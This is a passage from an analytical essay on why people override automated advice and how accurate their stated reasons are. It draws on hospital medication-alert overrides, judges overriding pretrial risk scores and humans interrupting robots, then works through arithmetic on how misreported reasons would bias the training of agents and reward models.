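"Inaccurate warning" ought to be the most useful override reason for anyone trying to improve the software, because staff who choose it are reporting that the software made a mistake. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined the use of this reason in six intensive-care units over five months. Staff could override an alert without explanation or choose one of six reasons, and they chose "inaccurate warning" for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%). Two reviewers checked the 93 of these that concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions.

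| Type of alert | Marked "inaccurate warning" | Override judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 93 | 61 (66%) |

Some warnings were plainly wrong. In one case, the software warned against potassium in salt water because the patient's record of a heparin allergy also listed salt water as an ingredient. But in 30 of the 40 appropriate allergy overrides, the warning was unnecessary because the patient had since taken the drug without trouble. The menu also offered "Patient tolerated before", which described these cases more exactly. Both answers are reasonable, but a program that sorted overrides by stated reason would treat the same situation as two different ones.

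The zero for drug interactions partly reflects how the reviewers defined a mistake. They judged an override inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the harm the alert warned about, however rare. By that standard, almost every interaction alert is accurate. Most of the 15 alerts concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the study suggests that doctors may have dismissed them because intensive-care patients are closely watched anyway. If so, the doctors resembled Sylvia, who chose her stockings because she wrongly believed they were the brightest. They gave their real reason, though the belief behind it was open to dispute. The researchers worked from old records, so they couldn't ask the doctors.

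Standards for what counts as an appropriate override vary widely. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides for drug interactions ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers in these studies considered the doctor's stated reason when judging whether an override was appropriate, so their verdicts are a poor independent test of whether the reason was true.

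### Menus without the right answer

Doctors who choose an override reason from a menu can pick only the reasons it lists. In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, a report for the American government's health research agency, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) found no standard list of override reasons, and each system seemed to use its own. When they drew up a common classification, they had to add categories missing from every menu they reviewed, including fuller descriptions of why patients decline treatment.

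The ten sites in Wright and colleagues' study each offered between 3 and 100 override reasons. The most common answer, some version of "will monitor or take precautions", was available at only five of them. Doctors at the other five who overrode an alert for that reason had to give a different reason or none. One site with a 16-item menu supplied about two-thirds of all the recorded reasons, so the totals largely reflect what that menu contained.

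Free-text explanations give some idea of which reasons the menus leave out. Only 18 of the 496 overrides in Slight and colleagues' sample came with a typed explanation. In six of these, the stated reason was that another clinician had recommended the drug, and in four it was that the patient no longer took one of the two drugs, neither of which was a menu option. A kidney-disease alert examined in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) had a similar gap. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 650 cases they said they would repeat the blood-pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. But in the free-text box they wrote that another doctor was responsible for the problem, that they disagreed with the advice, or that the alert had interrupted their work.

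*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case from two hospitals in Riyadh, based on 4.2 million overrides. The most common choice, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which merely repeats that a physician overrode the alert. Another 38% of entries read "no overridden reason selected". Apart from "other", the remaining options recorded that a doctor or pharmacist had reviewed, addressed or judged the matter, and none gave a medical reason. Yet two pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. Most of these doctors seem to have had a good reason available, but the menu had no option for it.

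### Haste

The Riyadh hospitals also had a free-text box, which doctors used 13,461 times. Of these entries, 68% were meaningless characters, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The figure covers only 0.3% of all overrides, so it is weak evidence of how carefully doctors chose from the menu. Their impatience is still easy to understand, because the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Most were duplicate warnings, and a doctor who made up a 9-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several at once.

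When staff choose an override reason from a menu, a random click made in haste looks like an answer. Wright and colleagues nevertheless found some evidence of such clicks. Seven of their ten sites used menus that included reasons irrelevant to drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because one list served every type of alert. Staff chose these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, or in about 4% of entries.

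This share can give a rough idea of how many clicks were careless. Suppose a share *ρ* of entries are random picks, and a share *q* of the options on the menu are irrelevant. If careful users never choose an irrelevant option, then

share of irrelevant entries = *ρq*

About half of the 177 reasons in the study were irrelevant to drug interactions. With *q* = 0.5, the observed 4% implies that about 8% of entries were random. But the sites' menus differed widely, and the formula assumes that careless users choose evenly from the whole list. Wright and colleagues think that many take the top option. If that option is plausible, such as "benefit outweighs risk", a user can choose it repeatedly without leaving any sign of carelessness.

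A long menu probably encourages people to skip the question or answer at random, as Wright and colleagues suggest, but length can't be the whole explanation. At two sites with only three options each, staff gave reasons for 82% and 8% of overrides. Two other sites required a reason, so they recorded one for every override, but that rate doesn't measure how accurate the reasons were.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes overriding as a habit that doctors can acquire from frequent false alarms, and one that leads them to miss alerts that matter. A doctor who overrides out of habit may not have considered the drug combination before the menu of reasons appeared. If so, they either came up with their reason after overriding the alert or took it from the menu.

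### Writing for the record

Hospitals collect doctors' reasons for overriding alerts partly for purposes that have little to do with understanding the decisions. Wright and colleagues list several besides improving the alerts. A recorded reason documents that the doctor knew of the danger, which may help if the patient comes to harm or sues. It can also save the pharmacist a phone call, and having to justify an override may make the doctor think again.

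A doctor who knows that a lawyer might read the entry has reason to choose the answer that sounds most responsible. "Will monitor as recommended" does this well because it acknowledges the danger and accepts the software's advice. The doctor need not be lying. They may think the form is for justifying their decision, just as Swati took a question about her stockings as a request to defend her choice.

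In other entries, staff passed responsibility to someone else. Staff at four of the ten sites could choose reasons such as "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician", and they chose reasons like these 52,886 times. Some were surely accurate, as when a specialist team had decided on the drug and someone else typed the order. But the software didn't necessarily notify the person the doctor had deferred to, and the doctor who placed the order often remained responsible for it.

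The records can't show how much of this is self-protection. Defensive answers would probably become more common as the possible harm increases, but so would sincere promises to monitor the patient. None of these studies tried a better test, which would be to assure some doctors that their answers will never enter the patient's chart and see whether the answers change.

### Judges and a risk score

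In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. A computer program may estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommend release or detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such hearings before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of them. As with a robot, the machine makes its proposal before the human intervenes. The study has the judges' decisions and a later survey about what mattered to them, but no record of a judge's reason for any particular override.

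The judges' overrides were mostly poor predictions. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score would have done if it had released the same share of defendants, while the other 10% did better. 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number at random. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so harder cases probably don't explain the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into 19 who were more likely to be accurate and 43 who were less likely to be, and compared how the two groups made decisions.

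One method was to fit weights to the judges' decisions, which estimates how strongly each factor was associated with release. Among defendants with the same risk score and otherwise similar records, the less accurate judges were 9.6 percentage points less likely to release someone without a telephone number and 9.1 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address. For the more accurate judges, the differences were 6.4 and 3.3 points. Neither factor was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups were also much less likely to release homeless people.

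These weights are in addition to the risk score. A judge who followed the score closely would already be giving weight to everything in it, so a small weight on a defendant's criminal record, for example, wouldn't mean the judge ignored the record. The weights may also partly reflect things missing from the data. Someone without a telephone number might have made a bad impression in court for some other reason.

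The effect of an unrelated case on a judge's decisions is better evidence of what actually causes them. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the first such case with those of judges who had not yet had one or never did. Release rates for other defendants averaged 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. Changes in the defendants' recorded characteristics predicted a drop of only 0.3 points. The additional detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct among released defendants.

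This is close to a planted cause, since judges don't choose when such a case reaches them. Suppose a judge normally releases 83 of every 100 defendants, the average in the main data. After the violent case, the judge would release about 78 and detain 22. Roughly 5 of those 22 would otherwise have been released, so the earlier case caused nearly a quarter of the detentions. As with the word-pair experiment and the detergent, nobody can say which ones. A judge who explained a detention by the defendant's long record could be entirely right about that defendant.

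The drop was 5.6 points for the less accurate judges, and the more accurate ones showed no drop, though the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant. The drop was clearly larger for non-white defendants (10.0 points) than for white defendants (0.7 points).

Angelova and colleagues then asked the judges what mattered to them. Working with the court system, they reached 40 of the 62 judges by e-mail in 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 33 agreed to take part, and 28 (45% of all the judges in the study) completed the relevant questions, rating 19 factors from 1 to 5. The table shows the fitted effects beside the share of judges who gave each factor above-median importance by the paper's measure.

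| Factor | Effect on release: more accurate judges | Effect on release: less accurate judges | Survey: judges giving it above-median importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless | −11.8 points | −13.6 points | Not asked |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 | Not asked |
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 | Not asked |
| Recent unrelated violent case | +0.2 | −5.6 | Not asked |
| Defendant is white | 0.0 | +1.4 | 7% (race) |
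| Financial resources | Not in the data | Not in the data | 50% |

The comparison is limited because the survey and the court data mostly cover different factors. The survey omitted some of the factors with the largest effects on release, and the court data omitted some that judges said mattered. A judge bothered by an out-of-state address might have given a high rating to "community ties", which 54% of the judges rated above the median. The survey also didn't ask about recent violent cases, so no judge had the chance to deny being influenced by one.

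The survey also concerned a slightly different decision. It asked how important each factor was in deciding whether to require cash bail, a sum the defendant must put up to be released, not why the judge had overridden the risk score or why a defendant had stayed in jail. Most of the hearings had taken place years before the survey.

Race is one of the few factors that appear in both the survey and the court data. Only 2 of the 28 judges gave it above-median importance, both in the less accurate group. Angelova and colleagues see a match with the court data, in which only that group was more likely to release white defendants than otherwise similar non-white ones. This match is weak because it rests on two judges. The other 15 less accurate judges who answered the survey may have been unaware of any influence of race, unwilling to admit it, or not subject to it. The paper reports only group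 averages, so we can't tell whether a given judge's answers fit that judge's own decisions.

### Explaining a single bad entry

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient on warfarin. The software warns that the combination can cause bleeding. The doctor overrides the warning, giving "will monitor" as her reason, and three weeks pass without a blood test. She may have meant to order the test and forgotten. Perhaps a specialist had asked for the antibiotic and the menu had no option for that. She may have picked the first option to get back to her patient, or chosen the answer that would look best if something went wrong. Or she may believe she overrode the alert because she planned to monitor the patient, when she would have overridden it anyway.

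When a doctor overrides the computer's advice by promising a test that is never done, the chart usually looks the same whether she forgot the test or made the promise only to protect herself. A note such as "check clotting on Friday", or a test ordered a week late, would suggest that she meant to do it. Comparing hospitals that offer different menus of reasons can show how often a missing option changes doctors' answers, but not whether it changed hers. Meaningless characters and irrelevant choices are signs of haste, and response times might reveal more of it. A hospital could also shuffle the order of the options to see how many doctors pick whatever is at the top.

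Confabulation is harder to detect, because a doctor can sincerely promise to monitor a patient, order the test on time, and still have overridden the alert for another reason. One could test for this by comparing how often doctors override otherwise similar alerts when monitoring is easy and when it is impossible. If the rates are the same, the prospect of monitoring isn't what leads them to override. None of these studies made that comparison, so they provide no estimate of how often doctors confabulate.

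Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) examined which alerts doctors at one hospital overrode and separately surveyed prescribers about their reasons. The reasons matched the override data. For example, doctors said that some alerts no longer applied, and the software did warn about pairs of blood thinners whenever a patient had been prescribed both within 14 days, even if never at the same time. Nisbett and Wilson would expect accurate reports in this case, since the fault was easy to see and came up repeatedly. The doctors were also describing a class of alerts from memory, without an order waiting on the screen.

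## What is known about people who interrupt robots

Hospitals have recorded millions of reasons for overrides but know much less about what prompted each one. Robotics laboratories usually have a detailed log of what the robot did before someone stepped in, but no record of the person's reason. Their researchers have had to guess what triggers an intervention, and some have begun to test their guesses against logs.

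### What learning algorithms assume

The simplest assumption is that people react to a single bad action. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes a method based on this assumption, called AIM, which learns to approximate the human's rule for stepping in. The robot then asks for help when its action seems to depart from what an expert would do. If people reacted only to single actions, an accurate reason for stepping in would always be about what the robot was doing at that moment.

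Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume instead that people step in when the expected gain is worth the effort. They use a probit model, a standard tool for describing choices between two options:

P(intervene) = Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*ₙ)] − *c*)

Here *Q* is the value of an action in situation *s*, *a*ₕ is what the person would do, *a*ₙ is what the robot will do next, and *c* is the effort of intervening. People have to decide before they see the robot's next action, so E averages over what they expect it to be. Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when the result is zero and rises as the result increases. The full model also averages over the actions the person might take.

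Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose the person's own action is worth 3, they expect the robot's to be worth 1, and the effort of intervening is 1. The net benefit of intervening is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so they intervene about 84% of the time. If the jar is plastic, a collision matters less, so they might expect the robot's action to be worth 2.5, and the probability falls to 31%.

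In this model, people interrupt a robot partly because of what they predict it will do. Someone may stop the robot because they expect it to hit the jar, when it was about to turn away. "It was going to hit the jar" would then be their real reason, even though the prediction was wrong and nothing in the log supports it.

When ten people supervised a robot arm fitting a block through a hole, the model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds did. But Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model considers only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, allow for waiting by assuming that people step in when the robot's recent errors add up to more than they will tolerate. Distracted or trusting people tolerate more, so they act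 later.

### Takeovers after stalled progress

*Q-OIL* tested the single-bad-action assumption on real interventions. Eight people familiar with remote-controlling robots each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned. This produced 24 runs and about 200,000 transitions, each a single step from one state to the next. The researchers separately trained a skilled policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of each possible action and *V*∗(*s*), roughly how close the robot is to success in state *s*.

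If people react to bad actions, the robot's actions should look worse in the states where people intervened. They hardly did: compared with the best available action, the robot's had nearly the same value in both kinds of state. Progress over the preceding steps differed more. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which *V*∗ had levelled off or fallen, so the researchers proposed that an intervention becomes likely when

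*V*∗(*s*ₜ) − *V*∗(*s*ₜ₋ₖ) < δ

In words, the robot's position has improved by less than a threshold δ over the last *k* steps.

Progress can stall without any one action looking bad. In tasks like these, *V*∗ is about γ*ᵈ*, where *d* is the number of steps to success and γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and a robot is 60 steps away, *V*∗ is 0.55. If the robot then makes 30 moves that bring it no closer, each move's value is 99% of the best move's. But after all 30, *V*∗ is still 0.55, when good moves would have raised it to 0.74. This also makes the finding about single actions less surprising, because one step rarely changes the value much, whether or not anyone intervenes.

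The rule predicts interventions only modestly well. The researchers tested it on interventions they had held back, alongside a rule based on individual poor actions and a random rule that predicted interventions at the same rate as people made them.

| Rule | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Poor single action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
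| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The random rule's score implies that people were intervening at about 84 of every 1,000 moments. The progress rule would flag roughly 290 of those moments, catching 51 of the 84 interventions and raising about 240 false alarms. The progress rule is better than the alternatives, but people often tolerated a stall, and about four in ten interventions happened when there was no stall by the rule's definition.

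The instructions may also have influenced the result. According to the paper's appendix, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or wasn't making enough progress. If the researchers had told them to do so, the logs partly show people following instructions.

The study also gives some evidence against a simple version of the gain-and-effort model. The human's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Participants may still have expected to do better and then made mistakes, since they were steering the arm with an unfamiliar kind of mouse. The researchers inferred all of this from logs and did not ask anyone for a reason, so the study can't show whether participants knew that stalled progress had prompted them to intervene.

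### Other influences on when people step in

In a larger study, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found no single dominant trigger for corrections. They analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people watching a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. They trained a model to predict the timing of corrections from seven features of the arm's motion, then removed one feature at a time. No removal made the predictions drastically worse, and removing the distance to the goal improved them.

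This does not necessarily conflict with the progress rule, because distance measures where the arm is, not how much closer it has come. The arm also followed smooth, planned paths, often towards the wrong hole, so it could make steady progress on the wrong task. What prompts people to intervene probably depends on how a robot tends to fail.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory comes closest to planting a cause for people's corrections. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise the shape-sorting task for 64 trials each. They set the robot to succeed, if left alone, on 25% of trials for half the participants and 75% for the other half. They expected people to trust the better robot more and correct it less readily.

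People corrected 9.8% of the better robot's trials that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2.0% of the worse robot's. They failed to correct 11.3% of the worse robot's failures, compared with 2.8% of the better robot's. People missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, which is evidence against tiredness as the explanation, even though the worse robot gave them three times as many failures to correct. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

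The robot's record therefore caused some interventions. Nobody asked the participants why they had intervened, but they could easily have cited the arm's latest movement and left out its record. If they had mentioned the record, they might have got its effect backwards, as the researchers did.

Operators sometimes intervene because of what happened in an earlier attempt at the task. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives its operator a written procedure. When the robot strays badly, the operator lets it continue until time runs out. If it strays twice at the same place, the operator steps in on the next attempt as soon as the deviation begins. The log of that attempt records a takeover after a small error that the operator had twice let pass. "It went wrong here before" would be an accurate reason, but an agent that processes one attempt at a time could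 not use it.

When more than one person is involved in an intervention, it may be unclear whom to ask for the reason. In *ROVE*, a supervisor who sees that a humanoid robot is about to fail pauses it, and an operator in motion-capture equipment then takes over. The operator could explain the correction but not necessarily the decision to intervene.

### Asking people why they stepped in

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 participants after each of four scenarios why they had intervened. In each scenario, participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore a different tunnel system and could intervene once by giving it a new place to go. The robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The researchers had arranged for the robot to fail at a certain point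 in each tunnel system, for instance by getting stuck in a narrow passage.

| | Novices | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Timing | Earliest | Later, closer to the arranged failure | Later, closer to the arranged failure |
| Average confidence out of 10 | 7.0 (7 people) | 4.2 (7 people) | 6.8 (5 people) |
| Sample reason | "The robot was stuck near a wall." | Waited 10 to 20 seconds, as it sometimes frees itself | Gave it time, but it was navigating inefficiently |

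Novices stepped in significantly earlier than either of the other groups. The statistical test treated all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so it probably overstates the certainty of this result. Only 19 participants gave usable confidence ratings. Novices were about as confident as the experienced operators, even though the novices' interventions did not detectably increase the area the robot explored. Participants rated their confidence in the interventions, so the ratings don't show how sure they were of their reasons.

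Jiang and colleagues use the stated reasons to explain the difference in timing. They suggest that novices respond to obvious signs, such as a stationary robot, while more experienced people give the robot time to recover. This is plausible, and it fits an experienced operator's admission that the robot might have corrected itself if the operator had been more patient. But the explanation assumes that the stated reasons are accurate, which the study did not test.

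Some of the reasons participants gave could be checked against the recordings. Novices tended to intervene before the arranged failure, yet those quoted often said that the robot was stuck. They may have seen a real but temporary pause, since the robot was also delayed at other points. The participant who described waiting 10 to 20 seconds was talking about a robot stuck against a wall in the third scenario. According to the paper, the robot in that scenario had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored. The recording would show whether the robot paused at a wall for that long, but not whether the pause caused the intervention.

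Zhu and colleagues asked people a narrower question and used the answers in training. After each intervention in simulated driving, an expert rated how late it had come, from 1 (the car had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it was too late to prevent a crash or similar failure). On a highway task, the car trained with these ratings crashed, left the road or otherwise failed in 34% of runs. The failure rate rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the ratings with the delays they had asked the expert to aim for.

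The ratings evidently contained useful information. But the scale describes the state of the car, so another person could have given many of the ratings by watching a recording. Zhu and colleagues assume, without testing it, that experts generally know afterwards how late they intervened.

Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports that in spring 2026 Tesla began requiring drivers who take over from its driver-assistance system to choose "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or to record a voice note. The system had nearly half a million subscribers. Some drivers told the site that they tap a random option to clear the screen, as some hospital staff seem to do. An earlier version of the menu had no option for navigation, so a driver who took over because of a wrong turn had to choose something else. Even when "Discomfort"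 is accurate, it doesn't identify what the car did.

People who supervise software agents give reasons similar to those of robot operators. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that users take over when an agent is stuck or repeating itself, when it ignores a preference such as a price limit, and sometimes before anything has gone wrong, especially on tasks where it has failed before. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), programmers said they intervened mainly because a coding agent had departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Those who said they intervened over misunderstandings were also more likely to want the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous. These two answers are consistent, but both are self-reports about behaviour in general rather than about a particular intervention.

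### Comparing the logs with the reasons

The broad reasons people give fit the logs fairly well. *Q-OIL* found that takeovers tended to follow stalled progress, and people in the tunnel study said that the robot was stuck, had not moved for some time or was going back over old ground. A reason that names one moment is more likely to mislead. For example, a robot arm might hover over a can for ten seconds, drifting left and right. The overseer takes control during a drift to the left and says, "It was moving away from the can." That is true, but the arm had already drifted left several times without prompting her to act. She probably wouldn't have stepped in without the ten-second delay, whereas the last drift probably only made her act a second or two sooner.

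This is an inference from different tasks, and no one has observed it directly. *Q-OIL*'s participants moved objects with a simulated arm and gave no reasons. Jiang and colleagues' participants guided a vehicle through tunnels, and nobody has measured the vehicle's progress in the same way. The tunnel study also shows that people can describe a cause spread over time, at least when the robot has visibly stopped. They may find this harder when the robot keeps moving but gets nowhere.

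No published study appears to have introduced a known cause for intervening in a robot-supervision task, asked overseers why they intervened, and compared their answers with that cause. The experiment on robot competence had a suitable cause but did not collect reasons. The tunnel study collected reasons, but everyone saw the same failures, so it can't show how any of them affected interventions. Replaying an episode with one factor changed would help fill this gap.

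Nobody has measured how often people confabulate when they explain why they stopped a robot. The rate probably varies with the cause of the intervention. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people should report the cause more accurately when they stepped in because a robot was pressed against a wall than when they stepped in because of how it had performed over the previous forty trials.

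## What happens when an agent is trained on stated reasons

Nobody has measured how often overseers misreport why they stepped in, but we can use simple arithmetic to work out how a given pattern of misreporting would change an agent's training data. The direction of the errors matters more than their number.

### From causes to reports

Suppose every intervention has one main cause *c* and the overseer gives one reason *r*. Let *p*(*c*) be the true share of interventions with each cause. The error table *M*(*r* | *c*) gives the probability of each stated reason for each cause. The share of interventions that reach the agent with reason *r* attached is then

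*q*(*r*) = Σ *M*(*r* | *c*) *p*(*c*)

where the sum runs over all the causes. The agent sees *q* and never sees *p*.

Suppose drivers intervene 100 times on an automated car. In 60 cases, they brake because of a cue the car can't detect, such as the sound of children. In the other 40, they intervene because of the car's speed. Drivers correctly report speed as the reason in 90% of the speed cases, but they also report it in half of the hidden-cue cases.

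| Actual cause | Driver says "speed" | Driver says "pedestrian" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Hidden pedestrian cue | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| All interventions | 66 | 34 | 100 |

In this made-up example, pedestrians caused most of the interventions, but the reports cite speed almost twice as often as pedestrians. Only 36 of the 66 "speed" reasons are true (55%), compared with 30 of the 34 "pedestrian" reasons (88%). Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts errors in this direction, because speed is an obvious and respectable reason for braking.

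Suppose instead that drivers misreport their reason in 30% of each kind of case. The data will contain 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46 "speed" reasons and 54 "pedestrian" reasons, so pedestrians still come first. The number of wrong reasons falls only from 34 to 30, but the errors now partly cancel out. When the error rate is the same for both causes, the formula for Wu's randomly reversed labels applies, so the shares move closer together but keep their order if the rate is below one half. With more than two causes, errors spread evenly over the wrong reasons also preserve the order if the correct reason remains more likely than any particular wrong one.

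Even a modest error rate can change which reason is reported more often if the errors mostly favor one reason. If drivers report 90% of the speed cases correctly, "speed" becomes the majority answer once they also report it in more than about 23% of the pedestrian cases.

### Why more reports do not help

The share of "speed" answers has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 reports and about half a point with 10,000. But the share settles at 66%, although speed caused 40% of the interventions, so the extra data only make the engineers more confident in the wrong ranking.

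Asking several people doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three overseers watch every drive, make errors independently at the rates in the table, and choose a reason by majority vote. The vote raises their accuracy on speed cases from 90% to 97% but leaves it at 50% on pedestrian cases. The number of "speed" verdicts rises from 66 to about 69, slightly further from the true number of speed cases.

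Engineers who knew the error table could recover the true totals. If *v* is the number of interventions caused by speed and *h* the number caused by the hidden cue, then

0.9*v* + 0.5*h* = 66
*v* + *h* = 100

Replacing *h* with 100 − *v* gives 0.4*v* = 16, so *v* = 40.

This correction fails if both causes produce the same reports. If drivers say "speed" 80% of the time whatever made them brake, the data will show 80 "speed" reasons whether speed caused 10 of the interventions or 90. If the two causes produce similar reports, the correction magnifies sampling error. In the example, dividing by 0.4 raises the standard error from 5 points to 12. Mistakes in the table also distort the estimate. If the engineers believed that drivers misreport 40% of the pedestrian cases when the true figure is 50%, they would calculate *v* = 52 and put speed first again. To build the table, they need to audit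 interventions whose causes they know some other way.

Even a perfect table corrects only the totals, because it doesn't show which 30 of the 66 "speed" reports are false. The agent could treat each one as 55% likely to be true, but that percentage depends on the mix of causes. Near a school, where pedestrians might cause 80 interventions in 100, drivers with the same error rates would give 58 "speed" reports, and only 18 of them would be true.

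### What the car learns

Suppose for now that the car has a sensor for pedestrians. Its engineers score each situation from 0 to 1 on speed and pedestrian presence, and weight each score by how often drivers cite that factor. The car brakes if the weighted total exceeds 0.5.

| Situation | Speed | Pedestrians | Total with true weights (0.40 and 0.60) | Total with reported weights (0.66 and 0.34) |
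|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on an empty road | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Slow beside a playground | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

With the true weights, the car brakes beside the playground and keeps going on the empty road. The reported weights make it do the opposite in both places.

If the pedestrian cue is hidden, as in the original example, the car can't properly use even the 34 "pedestrian" reports, but it can use the 30 false "speed" reports because it logged a speed for each. Some of those speeds may have been only 25 or 30 km/h, in which case the car learns that 25 km/h is too fast and slows down everywhere. This gives children some protection, but not enough, since the safety driver described earlier, who heard children behind a hedge, still braked on 60% of approaches at 25 km/h.

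A car trained on the interventions alone would make different mistakes. It would learn that braking was right in 100 situations, without being told what they had in common. It might start braking for things that tend to accompany hidden children, such as hedges, playground signs or the hour when school ends. These are imperfect substitutes, but some would work on new streets. It might also brake for something irrelevant, like the delivery van across the road. A true reason would help the car rule out the van, but a false reason of "speed" would lead it to rule out the hedges as well, so it would lose its best clue.

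### Reasons that name the right feature

Researchers have been training programs on human reasons for about two decades. In 2007 Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko used film reviews that annotators had marked as positive or negative. The annotators had also highlighted the passages that supported each verdict, which the researchers called annotator rationales. For each review, the researchers made copies with a highlighted passage removed, then trained a classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. It classified new reviews more accurately than a classifier trained on the verdicts alone. The experiment tested whether the highlights were useful, not whether those passages had led the annotators to their verdicts. The difference hardly matters for classifying reviews, since a passage of praise is evidence of a positive review whether or not it influenced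 the annotator.

In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez used reasons to teach a neural network what to ignore. They added a penalty to the usual training objective, roughly

Σ (*A*ᵢ × ∂log *ŷ*/∂*x*ᵢ)²

where *A*ᵢ is 1 if an annotation marks input *x*ᵢ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the network's prediction *ŷ* changes when that input changes. In one test, they put a grey patch on pictures of handwritten digits. During training its shade gave away the digit, but in the test it was random. An ordinary network relied on the patch and did badly in the test, while penalizing use of the patch restored most of the accuracy. The researchers had added the patches themselves, so they knew the annotations were true.

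*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from comparisons. In the paper's example, an annotator always prefers the robot to handle the larger of two cubes, but the larger cube is also always red. The choices alone don't show whether size or colour matters, so the annotator adds a reason, such as "the cube is larger".

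The system represents the robot's movement as a list of numbers φ and the reason as another list ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²)ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Both parts, φ∥ and φ⊥, contribute to the reward. Training makes the contribution of φ∥ alone predict the annotator's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes φ⊥ to contribute equally to both movements, so that nothing outside the stated reason can explain the choice.

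The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still preferred the right movement. These are the results for robots that saw the cubes through a camera:

| Test after the colour swap | Choices only | Reason added as an extra thing to predict | Strict splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, trained on two tasks | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| Pushing, trained on two tasks | 67.3% | 81.3% | 98.7% |
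| Average, trained on four tasks | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

The gain was much smaller when the robot received numerical data about the scene instead of pictures. With four tasks, the strict method averaged about 88% on that data, compared with 86% for choices alone.

A program that knew the correct rule, not a person, generated both the choices and the reasons. In a second set of experiments, where several factors affected the reward, the program picked each reason at random with a probability proportional to *e*^Δ, where Δ is how much that factor favoured the chosen movement. If a firm grip favoured the movement by 2 and a shorter path by 1, the program would name the grip 73% of the time. This simulated annotator can name a minor factor, but it is always most likely to name the biggest influence. Experiments that planted causes for people's choices don't show that the same is true of people.

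A false reason would probably do real damage in this training. If an annotator chose the larger cube for its size but said "because it is red", the training would allow only colour to explain the choice. Nothing in the training data would contradict that explanation, because the larger cube is always red. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable reasons. Their checks varied the wording and the number of reasons. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy on the picking task was still 78%, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task's choices alone. Since a few reasons had that much influence, a few false ones might also have a large effect.

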